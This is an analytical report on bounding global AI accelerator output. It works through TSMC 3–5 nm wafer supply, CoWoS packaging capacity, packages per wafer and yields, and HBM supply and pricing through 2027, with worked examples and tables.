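Over the whole year, the gap is 8%. Epoch AI suggests its fixed price may be the cause, because the real average price changes with the mix of customers and 3 nm variants. The last column only partly supports this explanation, because in two of the four quarters SemiAnalysis's count implies a price above Epoch AI's range. Either the range is too low or SemiAnalysis has undercounted.

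Taiwanese press reports put 3 nm capacity at around 130,000 wafers a month in early 2026, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes Up to 15% 3nm Price Hike in 2H26* (2026). That is close to both estimates of shipments for the last quarter of 2025, which work out at 133,000 a month from Epoch AI and 128,000 from SemiAnalysis. Comparing capacity with shipments can't show which estimate is better, but the close match makes a large error in either less likely.

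An upper bound on world wafer supply uses the lowest plausible wafer price and the lowest plausible share for TSMC. At $17,000 per wafer and an 85% share, the estimate for the fourth quarter of 2025 rises about 25%, from 445,000 wafers to 554,000.

The price assumption also goes out of date. TrendForce relays a report that TSMC would raise 3 nm prices by up to 15% in the second half of 2026 and by a further 5 to 10% in 2027. If the average price rose from $20,000 to $23,000 and the analyst kept using $20,000, the wafer count would be 15% too high. That would make a best estimate wrong, but an upper bound would still hold. A discount the analyst doesn't know about could make the upper bound too low, because the same revenue would then correspond to more wafers.

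### Why the logic bound is loose

Epoch AI estimates that the four big accelerator designers' share of the world's 3 to 5 nm wafers rose from 7.1% in 2024 to about 10% in 2025, with Nvidia alone at 7.4%. Its earlier estimate of 12% was higher partly because it assumed that logic wafers came 16 weeks before the finished accelerator, rather than 10. The longer gap matches 2025's accelerators with an earlier and smaller supply of wafers.

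Either figure allows far more production than actually occurred. TSMC shipped about 2.17 million wafers of its 5 nm family in 2025, as estimated by the revenue method. If all of them had carried H100-sized dies, with 44 good dies per wafer, they would have supplied 95 million good dies, enough for 47 million two-die packages. Nvidia had shipped about 3 million Blackwells by October 2025.

The 47 million figure is an upper bound, and no one thinks TSMC made that many. It includes wafers used for phones and PCs because they came from the same process families, and TSMC can reassign that capacity to other customers without building a new plant. If an analyst assumes that only a tenth of the wafers were available for accelerators, the result largely reflects that assumption.

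Estimating the wafers used in phones from phone sales and subtracting them gives an unreliable figure for the supply available to accelerators, because the amount subtracted is so large. If other products took 90% of the wafers and the analyst's estimate for them was off by 5%, the error would be 4.5% of world supply. That is nearly half of what the accelerators used, so a country could hide a great many accelerators within the error.

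### The 3 nm shortage of 2026

Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers in 2025 than all four accelerator designers combined, according to Epoch AI. But in 2026 the main accelerator families are moving to 3 nm, including Nvidia's Rubin, Google's newer TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3. In March, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) forecast in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* that AI would take just under 60% of 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. They called logic wafers the main bottleneck and said that CoWoS constraints were easing.

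Later reports agree about the shortage but not about its easing. TrendForce reported in May that 3 nm capacity had grown to between 160,000 and 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter but was still well short of demand. In September Chen said that 3 nm, 2 nm and CoWoS were all in short supply and that Amazon's chip unit was receiving more 3 nm capacity.

The logic bound has tightened considerably, at least for accelerators made at 3 nm. If AI already takes 60% of 3 nm wafers, giving it the rest would raise output to at most 1.7 times the actual level, compared with eight to ten times across all advanced wafers in 2025. At the 86% share forecast for 2027, the multiple would be under 1.2. These ratios are for all AI chips, since the forecast includes central processors and networking chips, so accelerator output alone could rise by more.

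Several things keep the bound from being as tight as that in practice:

- Chiam and colleagues expected Blackwell to outsell Rubin in 2026. Blackwell uses the 5 nm family, so a limit on 3 nm wafers doesn't constrain it.
- AMD's next accelerator, the MI400, has its compute dies on 2 nm. A count of 3 to 5 nm wafers would miss them.
- TSMC's stated capacity is not a hard limit. Chiam and colleagues expected it to run its 3 nm lines at more than 100% in the second half of 2026, partly by moving some production steps to other plants.
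- Samsung has won part of Tesla's AI chip production and, according to the same article, has entered Nvidia's data-centre supply chain.

Chiam and colleagues at SemiAnalysis calculate that moving a quarter of the 437,000 3 nm smartphone wafers planned for 2026 to accelerators would allow about 0.7 million more Rubins or 1.5 million more TPU v7s. For Rubin, that is between six and seven packages per wafer. If Rubin's compute dies are about the size of the H100's, 44 good dies per wafer would be enough for 22 packages, which use two dies each. A yield of about 21% would explain the gap. Another possible explanation is that the calculation also counts each Rubin's share of the 3 nm silicon elsewhere in the server, such as the Vera processor and the network switches. This seems more likely, but a low yield is hard to rule out without a published 3 nm figure. An upper bound has to use 22 packages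 per wafer, which makes it more than three times as high as one based on SemiAnalysis's calculation.

The reserve of phone wafers should shrink further at 2 nm. SemiAnalysis projects that Apple's share of TSMC's leading process will fall from nearly 100% at 3 nm to less than half at 2 nm as AI chips take up more of the capacity. For now, wafers diverted from phones can become accelerators only if there is enough HBM and packaging capacity. Chiam and colleagues say TSMC plans its CoWoS expansion around the supply of 3 nm wafers, since extra packaging lines would have nothing to package.

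## From CoWoS capacity to finished packages

The CoWoS bound comes from multiplying five numbers:

packages = average monthly capacity × months × share used for accelerators × packages per wafer × packaging yield

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity. In 2023 its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors that capacity would double the following year but added, "I will not give you the exact number" (Shilov 2023, *TSMC*). Analysts therefore rely on press reports, many of which come from companies that sell packaging equipment to TSMC.

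### From monthly capacity to wafers per year

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a range for capacity at the end of each year, based on such reports. The last column below assumes that capacity grew linearly from one range's midpoint to the next.

| End of | Wafers per month | Midpoint | Wafers during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | 14,500 | – |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 37,500 | 312,000 |
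| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 70,000 | 645,000 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 90,000–110,000 | 100,000 | 1,020,000 |

Multiplying the year-end monthly rate by twelve is a common mistake. It gives 840,000 wafers for 2025, which is 30% too high, and overstates 2024, when capacity grew faster, by 44%.

Straight-line growth is also an assumption. TSMC's lines could have processed 840,000 wafers in 2025 if it had installed all of that year's new equipment on 1 January, but only 450,000 if it had installed it all on 31 December. Someone who has only year-end figures can therefore defend 840,000 as a ceiling, though it is a poor estimate. The top of Epoch AI's range would raise the ceiling to 900,000. A mid-year figure would make the ceiling much more useful. If capacity was at most 54,000 wafers a month until the end of June and at most 70,000 after that, the ceiling falls to 744,000.

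The year-end figures are uncertain too. TweakTown's *TSMC to expand CoWoS equipment orders* cites a 2024 report from the Taiwanese trade newspaper DigiTimes that put 2023 capacity at 18,000 wafers a month, above the top of Epoch AI's range. Epoch AI's numbers for 2024 are also slightly inconsistent. It estimates that Nvidia used 187,000 wafers, or 53.4% of capacity, which implies a total of 350,000, but interpolating between the highest year-end figures gives only 336,000.

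### Who uses the wafers

Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia used 377,000 CoWoS wafers (58.5% of capacity), Google 81,000 and AMD 55,000. With Amazon included, the four designers used about 87%. The remaining wafers, about 84,000, would be enough for 1.2 million Blackwell packages at a 90% yield. No public figure shows how much of this remainder was idle capacity. A best estimate can leave it out, but an upper bound has to assume all of it went to accelerators.

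Estimates of one company's share vary more. Epoch AI assumed 63 to 70% for Nvidia when it calculated the cost of a B200. The investment bank UBS forecast that Nvidia would need 678,000 wafers in 2026, almost 40% more than in 2025, according to Huanqiu's *瑞银报告:英伟达 2026 年 CoWoS 晶圆需求同比涨 40% 台积电产能难满足*. KeyBanc, another investment bank, forecast 650,000 "units", presumably wafers, a rise of 76%, according to *Nvidia Cuts Rubin GPU Output Forecast to 1.5M Units*. The two forecasts for 2026 are within 5% of each other, but their growth rates imply about 485,000 wafers for 2025 from UBS and 370,000 from KeyBanc. At 16 Blackwells per wafer, the difference is over 1.8 million accelerators, even though 2025 was mostly over when UBS wrote its report.

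Some estimates start from a customer's share of CoWoS revenue, which is different from its share of wafers. Epoch AI puts the price of a CoWoS-L wafer at $17,000 and a CoWoS-S wafer at $12,000. At those prices, if one customer bought 60% of the wafers, all CoWoS-L, and everyone else bought CoWoS-S, that customer would account for 68% of the revenue.

Allocations also change after customers reserve capacity. Zuhair, in *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC’s Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead*, described a DigiTimes report that Nvidia had reserved more than half of the 2026 capacity. But customers can give capacity back. According to a Morgan Stanley note relayed by Wccftech, AMD, Broadcom and others were releasing CoWoS-S capacity because of weak demand, and Nvidia could convert it to CoWoS-L for one of its Blackwell products. In September 2026 Chen reported that TSMC was again adjusting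 its allocations as customers' orders changed.

The difference between the two variants also explains how lines could stand idle during a shortage. In mid-2025, according to Epoch AI, inventories built up in CoWoS-S while CoWoS-L, which Blackwell needs, stayed tight. A single total for CoWoS capacity doesn't show this difference, but an upper bound on Blackwell production should still include the CoWoS-S lines because TSMC can convert them. Missing parts can also idle a line. KeyBanc cut its Rubin forecast from 2 million to 1.5 million packages because Rubin's memory was delayed, even though it expected Nvidia's CoWoS allocation to grow.

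### Processors that are not accelerators

CoWoS has always been used for other chips as well as accelerators. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2023 that its uses included networking chips and FPGAs (chips that customers can reconfigure after manufacture), although AI accounted for the vast majority of demand.

Server CPUs are becoming a larger use of CoWoS capacity. In July 2026 the Japanese bank Mizuho raised its forecast of TSMC's 2026 CoWoS capacity from 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month, citing a surge in AI-driven demand for server processors, according to TechNews' *對手看不到車尾燈！外資瑞穗證券上修台積電先進製程與先進封裝產能* (2026). Morgan Stanley expects processors for AI agents to increase AMD's use of CoWoS in 2027 and reduce Nvidia's share, according to Yang's *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (2026).

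If all of Mizuho's extra 20,000 wafers a month went to central processors, an analyst who assumed they were used for Blackwells would overcount accelerators by 3.8 million a year. The result would still be a valid upper bound on accelerator production, but a looser one than the same calculation gave in 2024.

### How many packages fit on a wafer

The number of packages per wafer depends on the size of the interposer. Epoch AI notes that chip designers and TSMC don't disclose this number, so it estimates the interposer's size by laying out the dies, allowing 11 by 11 mm for each HBM stack. It then counts how many interposers fit on a 300 mm wafer, with some loss at the edge.

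The H100's compute die is about 26 by 31.3 mm, with three HBM positions on each side, counting the dummy. A column of three stacks is 33 mm long, and the die with a column on each side is 48 mm wide, so the parts cover 48 by 33 mm. Assuming gaps and margins add 2 mm in each direction, the interposer is 50 by 35 mm, or 1,750 mm². A straight grid fits 28 of these on a wafer with a 3 mm edge loss, or 31 without any gaps.

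Blackwell's two compute dies are about 800 mm² each. If they meet along their long sides, with four HBM stacks on each side of the pair, the parts cover 52 by 52.8 mm. With the same allowance for gaps, the interposer is 54 by 54.8 mm, or about 2,960 mm², and 16 fit on a wafer. Even without the gaps, a 17th wouldn't fit in a straight grid. This count matches the wafer in Huang's film.

| | H100 | Blackwell |
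|---|---|---|
| CoWoS variant | CoWoS-S | CoWoS-L |
| Interposer, with gaps | 1,750 mm² | 2,960 mm² |
| Packages per wafer, straight grid | 28 | 16 |
| Packages per wafer, rim formula | 23 | 11 |

The last row uses the approximation from the section on logic wafers. That approximation was about 10% too low for the H100 die, but it is almost a third too low for a Blackwell interposer.

UBS expected Nvidia to produce more than 7.4 million GPUs from its 678,000 wafers, which is also about 11 per wafer. The match may be a coincidence. Rubin packages have two extra dies and probably need larger interposers, some packages fail, and some of the wafers may have been for other chips or for packages still unfinished at the end of the year. Counting dies instead of packages can't explain the low figure, because 7.4 million dies would mean only five or six packages per wafer. A bound on Blackwell production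 should still use 16 packages per wafer.

Interposers are still growing, so the same wafer capacity produces fewer packages over time. TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Capacity Reportedly Falls Short of GPU Demand* (2024) warned of this effect before Blackwell went on sale. TSMC's *CoWoS®* page recommends CoWoS-S only for interposers up to 3.3 times the reticle limit, about 2,700 mm², and other variants above that. TSMC plans interposers 14 times the reticle limit, with 24 HBM stacks each, by the end of the decade, according to Tom's Hardware. Each would cover about 12,000 mm². A 300 mm wafer has almost six times that area, but because it is round, only two or three of these rectangular interposers would fit on it. Continuing to assume 16 packages per wafer would then overestimate output at least fivefold.

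### Packaging yield

Epoch AI uses packaging yields of 95 to 99% for CoWoS-S, which was already mature when Hopper production grew. It is less certain about CoWoS-L yields, and its B200 cost estimate uses a range of 65 to 95%.

According to a Morgan Stanley note described in Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s 2U Air-Cooled MGX GB200 NVL2 Still Suffers From “Thermal Issues”*, Nvidia discovered the low yields of early Blackwell chips only after packaging and had to scrap finished packages along with their HBM. Nvidia fixed the problem by changing the masks, the patterns from which lithography machines print a chip. It reportedly redesigned the GPU's top metal layers and the bumps that connect it to the interposer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shifts to CoWoS-L packaging for Blackwell GPU production ramp-up*. Epoch AI dates the fix to late 2024.

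The fault was at least partly in the compute die, but wafer test didn't catch it, so the losses reduced the packaging yield instead of the die yield. An analyst who took a healthy die yield from one source and a typical packaging yield from another would have missed these losses. At a packaging yield of 65%, 10,000 CoWoS wafers with 16 Blackwells each would produce 104,000 good packages. The other 56,000 would waste 112,000 compute dies and 448,000 HBM stacks.

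TSMC's CoWoS yields have since improved, to above 98% by May 2026, according to Chen (2026) in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*. If so, an upper bound that assumes 100% yield is only about 2% too high. But a new product's yield can be lower in its first months, as Blackwell's was, so a best estimate for a new product should start below 98%.

### Two worked examples

The table below uses the interpolated capacity and Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's share. It assumes that all of Nvidia's wafers carried H100-sized Hopper packages in 2024 and Blackwells in 2025. The CoWoS-S yield is 97%, in the middle of Epoch AI's range. The CoWoS-L yield is 90%, towards the top of its range because yields improved during the year.

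| Step | Hopper, 2024 | Blackwell, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly capacity, start to end of year | 14,500 to 37,500 | 37,500 to 70,000 |
| CoWoS wafers in the year | 312,000 | 645,000 |
| Nvidia's share | 53.4% | 58.5% |
| Nvidia's wafers | 167,000 | 377,000 |
| × packages per wafer | 28 | 16 |
| × packaging yield | 97% | 90% |
| Finished packages | 4.5 million | 5.4 million |

Nvidia's wafers more than doubled, but its packages rose by only a fifth. Both results are best estimates and are sensitive to the inputs. With Epoch AI's direct figure of 187,000 wafers for 2024, the Hopper total would be 5.1 million. Nvidia also made Hoppers in 2025, and if a tenth of the wafers in 2025 had carried them, that year's total would be 5.9 million packages instead of 5.4 million.

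For an upper bound on 2025, interpolating between the top of Epoch AI's ranges gives 690,000 wafers, and the packaging yield becomes 100%. The ceiling then depends mostly on what the analyst assumes about customers and products:

| Assumptions for 2025 | Ceiling (packages) |
|---|---|
| 690,000 wafers, 70% for Nvidia, all Blackwell | 7.7 million |
| 690,000 wafers, all Blackwell | 11.0 million |
| 900,000 wafers (75,000 a month all year), all Blackwell | 14.4 million |
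| 690,000 wafers, all H100-sized packages without gaps | 21.4 million |

The last ceiling is the highest because more of the smaller packages fit on each wafer. But if each Blackwell counts as 2.5 H100s, 11.0 million Blackwells equal 27.6 million H100-equivalents, more computing power than the 21.4 million Hoppers provide. An analyst who doesn't know the product mix therefore needs to assume small packages to set an upper limit on the number of accelerators, and the packages that provide the most computing power per wafer to set one on total computing power.

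### Why a capacity forecast is not a ceiling

The examples so far use past capacity, but estimates of future production depend on forecasts, and several have been far too low. In the 2024 report relayed by TweakTown, DigiTimes forecast 50,000 wafers a month in 2025 and 55,000 or more in 2026. In mid-2025 DIGITIMES expected 88,000 by the end of 2026 and thought a shortage that year was unlikely. By July 2026, equipment makers cited in Eastmoney's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026) expected more than 130,000 by the end of the year, and TSMC still described its capacity as extremely tight.

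Other forecasts were more accurate. In May 2024 TrendForce expected nearly 40,000 wafers a month by the end of that year. It said capacity could nearly double in 2025, while TrendForce's *Blackwell Shipments Imminent, Total CoWoS Capacity Expected to Surge by Over 70%* (2024) predicted growth of over 70%. Capacity grew 87% by Epoch AI's midpoints. In November 2025 Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for the end of 2026 from 100,000 wafers a month to at least 120,000–130,000, according to Deep News' *Morgan Stanley Raises TSMC's CoWoS Capacity Forecast* (2025).

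| Source | Date of forecast | Capacity forecast for | Wafers per month | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce | May 2024 | end of 2024 | nearly 40,000 | 35,000–40,000 |
| TweakTown | 2024 | 2025 | 50,000 | 65,000–75,000 |
| TweakTown | 2024 | 2026 | 55,000 or more | about 130,000 |
| DIGITIMES | mid-2025 | end of 2026 | 88,000 | about 130,000 |
| Deep News | November 2025 | end of 2026 | 120,000–130,000 | about 130,000 |

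An analyst in 2024 who took the DigiTimes figures as a limit would have calculated 630,000 wafers for 2026, or 10.1 million Blackwell packages at 100% yield. Growth from 70,000 to 130,000 wafers a month over the year gives 1.2 million wafers, or 19.2 million packages. Even the most generous yield and packing assumptions would not have made the first figure a valid upper bound, because the capacity estimate was too low. Epoch AI's forecast range for the end of 2026, which reaches at most 110,000 wafers a month, now looks too low as well.

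These forecasts can be reasonable guesses about TSMC's plans, but they don't limit how much capacity it adds, because TSMC can change its plans when customers ask for more. Morgan Stanley's November revision followed Huang's visit to Taiwan to secure capacity for Rubin, after which TSMC reportedly decided to add 20,000 wafers a month.

Equipment gives a firmer limit, but only for the next two or three quarters. New packaging tools take at least seven to nine months from order to delivery, and in July 2026 TSMC had not yet settled how to divide its next orders among suppliers, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*. Tools ordered that month could not have arrived before February 2027, so a list of the tools TSMC had already installed and ordered would set an upper limit on its capacity until then. The limit would also need to include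 equipment that TSMC could move from other work, since Patel and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that some lines for packaging phone chips could perform several CoWoS steps.

Estimates beyond that vary widely. According to Eastmoney, the July target of about 200,000 wafers a month for 2027 was probably low, and optimists hoped for 240,000 to 260,000 by the end of that year. In September, AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gave 260,000 as TSMC's plan for 2028. Rising from 130,000 a month to the July target would mean about 2 million wafers in 2027, and rising to 260,000 would mean about 2.3 million. At 16 packages per wafer, the difference is 5.8 million Blackwell-sized accelerators, more than Nvidia's entire 2025 output in the worked example.

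## From high-bandwidth memory supply to accelerators

CoWoS lines also need HBM, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. These companies start with wafers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers and phones, and add through-silicon vias (TSVs), vertical connections that let stacked dies communicate. They then bond eight or twelve DRAM dies on top of a base die.

One bad bond can ruin a stack, so taller stacks fail more often. If each bond had a 99% chance of working, about 92% of eight-die stacks and 89% of twelve-die stacks would work. TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2025) names yield and customer certification as limits on supply, but the makers don't publish their yields.

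### Wafers, stacks, gigabytes and dollars

Analysts measure HBM supply in four units. Converting each one into packages requires different information, but every conversion also requires the packaging yield.

| Supply measured in | Also needed |
|---|---|
| DRAM wafers | dies per wafer, yield, gigabytes per die, gigabytes per package |
| Stacks | stacks per package |
| Gigabytes | gigabytes per package |
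| Dollars | price per gigabyte, gigabytes per package |

A wafer of HBM holds much less memory than a wafer of ordinary DRAM. Silicon Almanac's *HBM in two pages* cites Micron's figure that HBM3E, the generation used in Blackwell, needs about three times as much wafer per bit as DDR5, the standard memory for servers and PCs. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) forecasts that HBM will take 22% of the three makers' DRAM wafers by the end of 2026 but supply only 9% of their bits, which implies a similar ratio of 2.9.

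Memory makers can also move wafers between HBM and ordinary DRAM. TrendForce estimates that DDR5 server memory began to earn more per wafer than HBM in early 2026. By June, SK Hynix was slowing its conversion of lines to HBM4, the next generation of HBM, and shifting capacity to ordinary DRAM, according to Korean reports cited in *DRAM price surge tests South Korean memory makers' HBM4 push* (Chiang, 2026).

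Counting stacks ignores their capacity, which is 16 GB each in the H100, 24 GB in the B200 and 36 GB in the B300. Counting gigabytes accounts for capacity but can still combine generations that aren't interchangeable. For example, a Blackwell package can't use the older HBM2e. Dollar figures are the easiest to find in company accounts, but they are the furthest from a physical count.

### Rebuilding the market from two suppliers

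The makers don't consistently report HBM revenue on its own. Micron's *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), for example, give $10 billion for HBM and two other kinds of server memory combined. Epoch AI therefore estimates each quarter's market from whichever supplier has disclosed the most useful figure:

global HBM market = supplier's HBM revenue ÷ supplier's share of the HBM market

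SK Hynix said HBM was about 30% of its DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2024 and 40% in the fourth. Suppose, with invented round numbers, that it earned $10 billion from DRAM in a quarter, 40% of it from HBM, and had 55% of the HBM market. Its HBM revenue would be $4 billion, and the whole HBM market would be $4 billion ÷ 0.55, or $7.3 billion. The market would be $8 billion if its share were 50%, and $6.7 billion if its share were 60%.

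The shares, which come from the market research firm Counterpoint Research, are also estimates. The calculation accounts for Samsung only through these shares. If Counterpoint underestimates Samsung's sales, its estimate of SK Hynix's share will be too large and the calculated market will be too small.

Micron sometimes reports its HBM revenue directly. In the quarter that ended in August 2025, it was nearly $2 billion. That would be about 21% of Epoch AI's $9.5 billion figure for July to September, although the two periods are offset by a month.

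| Billions of dollars | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Sum | Micron's annual figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 7.5 | 18.4 | about 18 |
| 2025 | 6.5 | 7.9 | 9.5 | 11.2 | 35.1 | about 35 |

The sums of Epoch AI's quarterly estimates agree with Micron's annual figures, but Epoch AI checked the estimates against those same figures, so the agreement isn't independent evidence. Goldman Sachs's separate estimate of $36 billion for 2025 is better support. Micron also raised its figure for the 2024 market from $16 billion in December 2024 to about $18 billion six months later, according to Silicon Almanac. Epoch AI trusts the annual totals more than the estimate for any single quarter.

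### From dollars to packages

To convert revenue into a number of accelerators, the analyst divides twice:

packages = HBM revenue ÷ (price per gigabyte × gigabytes per package)

At $15 per gigabyte, the memory in a 288 GB B300 costs $4,320, so $35 billion of memory would be enough for 8.1 million B300s before packaging losses. The table shows the result for other prices and packages.

| Price per GB | H100 (80 GB) | B200 (192 GB) | B300 (288 GB) |
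|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 43.8 million | 18.2 million | 12.2 million |
| $15 | 29.2 million | 12.2 million | 8.1 million |
| $20 | 21.9 million | 9.1 million | 6.1 million |

The assumed price alone can therefore change a dollar-based bound by a factor of two. As with wafers, an upper bound needs the lowest plausible price.

Published prices narrow the range for 2025. S&P Global (2025) reports an average analyst estimate of $1.49 per unit for Micron's HBM. If the unit is a gigabit, an eighth of a gigabyte, that is about $12 per gigabyte. Sean (2026), in *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*, gives TrendForce's 2026 average as $1.67 per gigabit, or about $13.40 per gigabyte. TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026) describes that as a slight dip from 2025, so the 2025 average was probably a little higher.

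At $13.40 per gigabyte, the 2025 high-bandwidth memory market amounts to 2.6 billion gigabytes, enough for 9.1 million B300s. A price of $12 per gigabyte raises that to 10.1 million, which is a safer ceiling.

### What the price rise of 2027 does to the method

HBM makers usually agree prices a year at a time. By December 2025, Micron had settled price and volume for its entire 2026 HBM supply, including HBM4. HBM prices therefore stayed nearly flat in 2026 while ordinary DRAM became much more expensive. In January, S&P Global (2026) reported that analysts expected Samsung's revenue per bit of ordinary DRAM to rise 116% over the year. An analyst who assumed that HBM prices rose in line with ordinary DRAM prices would have greatly overestimated them.

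HBM prices are now catching up. Sean reports that TrendForce expects the average price to rise 122% in 2027, to $3.70 per gigabit, or $29.60 per gigabyte. SK Hynix told investors in October that it had settled 2027 volumes and prices with its main customers (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영"*). In September, Micron said it had agreements for most of its 2027 HBM supply at much higher prices.

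A single average also covers a wide range of prices. *삼성전자 HBM, 내년 '1위' 올라서나…10월 가격 협상도 주도* (권, 2026) reports that TrendForce expects HBM3E to cost $18 to $20 per gigabyte in 2027, while Sean gives TrendForce's range for HBM4 as $24 to $44. Prices for the same product also vary by customer. According to *“HBM4 헐값이라더니”…美 IB가 본 SK하이닉스 가격은 달랐다* (박, 2026), the investment bank Cantor heard at an industry conference in August that SK Hynix's HBM4 would cost Nvidia $32 per gigabyte, Broadcom $36 and AMD $40.

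TrendForce said at a Goldman Sachs webinar in October that HBM revenue would grow by more than 230% in 2027, to over $200 billion. That implies revenue of about $60 billion in 2026. The next table converts both years' revenue into packages of 288 GB.

| Revenue | Price per GB | Gigabytes | Packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, $60.6 billion | $13.40 (2026 average) | 4.5 billion | 15.7 million |
| 2027, $200 billion | $29.60 (2027 average) | 6.8 billion | 23.5 million |
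| 2027, $200 billion | $13.40 (out of date) | 14.9 billion | 51.8 million |
| 2027, $200 billion | $40 (AMD's HBM4 price) | 5.0 billion | 17.4 million |

Revenue more than triples, but the amount of memory grows by only about half. Using the 2026 price would put the 2027 ceiling at more than twice the expected amount of memory, which is valid but too loose to be of much use. Applying AMD's HBM4 price to the whole market is worse, because it puts the ceiling about a quarter below the amount TrendForce expects.

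Two earlier forecasts provide a check on the 2026 estimate. In October 2025, TrendForce (2025) expected HBM consumption to rise 70% in 2026. A 70% rise from 2.6 billion gigabytes gives about 4.5 billion, the same as the revenue method. In May 2025, TrendForce (2025) had forecast shipments of "over 30 billion gigabits", or 3.75 billion gigabytes. That figure was correct as a minimum but would have been too low as a maximum, like the CoWoS forecasts of the same period.

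Contracts complicate the dollar method in other ways. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2025) says that pricing is shifting from bits to wafers. Under wafer pricing, the price per gigabyte depends on the yield, so the analyst again needs a number that the makers keep secret. Buyers also pay or commit large sums long before delivery. Micron's customers have committed $32 billion under long-term contracts, mostly as cash deposits. Nvidia's supply commitments reached $390 billion at the end of October 2026, and the latest increase was mainly for memory over several years. Treating such sums as the year's HBM revenue would count memory that has not been made yet.

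### A bound from stacking capacity

Physical capacity sets a ceiling on HBM output that doesn't depend on price. The number of wafers on which the makers can form TSVs gives a much tighter ceiling than the total number of DRAM wafers, about four-fifths of which go to other products. Sean cites TrendForce estimates of 200,000 TSV wafers a month for SK Hynix and 180,000 for Samsung, rising to 260,000 and 280,000 respectively by the end of 2027.

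These figures leave out Micron, so they can't bound world supply on their own. According to 권, Counterpoint expects Samsung and SK Hynix to ship 79% of all HBM in 2026, so dividing their capacity by 0.79 roughly allows for Micron. The calculation below also assumes that every DRAM die works, holds 3 GB (as in a B300's twelve-die stacks), and fills the 11 by 11 mm that Epoch AI allows for a stack.

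| Step, for 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
| Samsung and SK Hynix, 380,000 wafers × 12 months | 4.56 million wafers |
| ÷ 0.79, to include Micron | 5.77 million wafers |
| × 508 dies per wafer (straight grid, 3 mm edge loss) | 2.93 billion dies |
| ÷ 12 dies per stack | 244 million stacks |
| × 36 GB per stack | 8.8 billion GB |
| ÷ 288 GB per package | 30.5 million packages |

This ceiling is almost twice the 15.7 million packages calculated from revenue. Low yields and capacity growth during the year probably each explain part of the difference, since TrendForce put SK Hynix's capacity at only 150,000 wafers a month in October 2025. Samsung's capacity is 90% of SK Hynix's, yet Counterpoint expects it to ship only 68% as much HBM, so the two companies don't produce the same amount per wafer of capacity. The allowance for Micron is the weakest step. If Micron gets less memory from each wafer than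 its rivals, it has more capacity than the calculation assumes, and better yields could later turn that capacity into more HBM.

### Designers can use less memory

The amount of memory per package can also change. Sean reports that GPU designers are moving from twelve-die to eight-die HBM4 stacks, and that TrendForce expects eight-die stacks to overtake twelve-die stacks in the second half of 2027. Samsung and SK Hynix aim to start volume shipments of eight-die stacks to Nvidia in the second quarter of 2027 (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia*). With eight dies per stack, the same supply of DRAM dies makes 50% more stacks. The 6.8 billion gigabytes expected in 2027 would fill 35 million packages at 192 GB each, compared with 23.5 million at 288 GB.

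Cantor's contacts said that Nvidia was doing this so that it could still ship about 15 million GPUs despite scarce memory. TrendForce forecasts that Nvidia will account for 42% of HBM demand in 2027. If that share is measured in gigabytes, Nvidia gets 2.8 billion GB, or 189 GB for each of 15 million packages, which is close to the 192 GB that eight of the shorter stacks hold. But if the "GPUs" are dies, there are only 7.5 million two-die packages with 379 GB each, which is close to the 384 GB that TrendForce expected in June for Rubin Ultra. Both readings fit the numbers, so we can't tell from them which unit Cantor's contacts meant.

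An upper bound on accelerator production should assume the least memory per accelerator that a designer could plausibly ship, rather than the amount specified on a roadmap, which is only a plan.

### When memory limits production

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon took about two-thirds of the world's HBM by value in 2024 and about 90% in 2025. Nvidia's share rose from 46% to 69%. Over the same period, the four companies' share of CoWoS fell.

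| Quarter | Share of HBM | Share of CoWoS |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 64% | 98% |
| Q1 2025 | 85% | 99% |
| Q4 2025 | 97% | 84% |

Chinese companies were buying large quantities of HBM in late 2024, before US export controls took effect, so the four designers' low share doesn't mean that a third of the memory went unsold. The controls then left more for the four designers, whose new packages needed far more memory than the H100.

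Comparing the two supplies shows which one sets the limit for a given product:

break-even memory per package = gigabytes of HBM ÷ (CoWoS wafers × packages per wafer)

In 2025 there were about 645,000 CoWoS wafers, with room for 10.3 million Blackwells. Dividing 2.6 billion gigabytes of HBM among them gives about 250 GB each. If each package uses more than that, HBM runs out first, and if it uses less, CoWoS does. Packaging yield doesn't change this threshold, because a failed package wastes both. CoWoS would therefore have limited production in a year of making only B200s, which use 192 GB each, while HBM would have limited it in a year of making only B300s, which use 288 GB. The B300 made up a growing part of Nvidia's output in late 2025, which is when Epoch AI finds that HBM became the tighter input.

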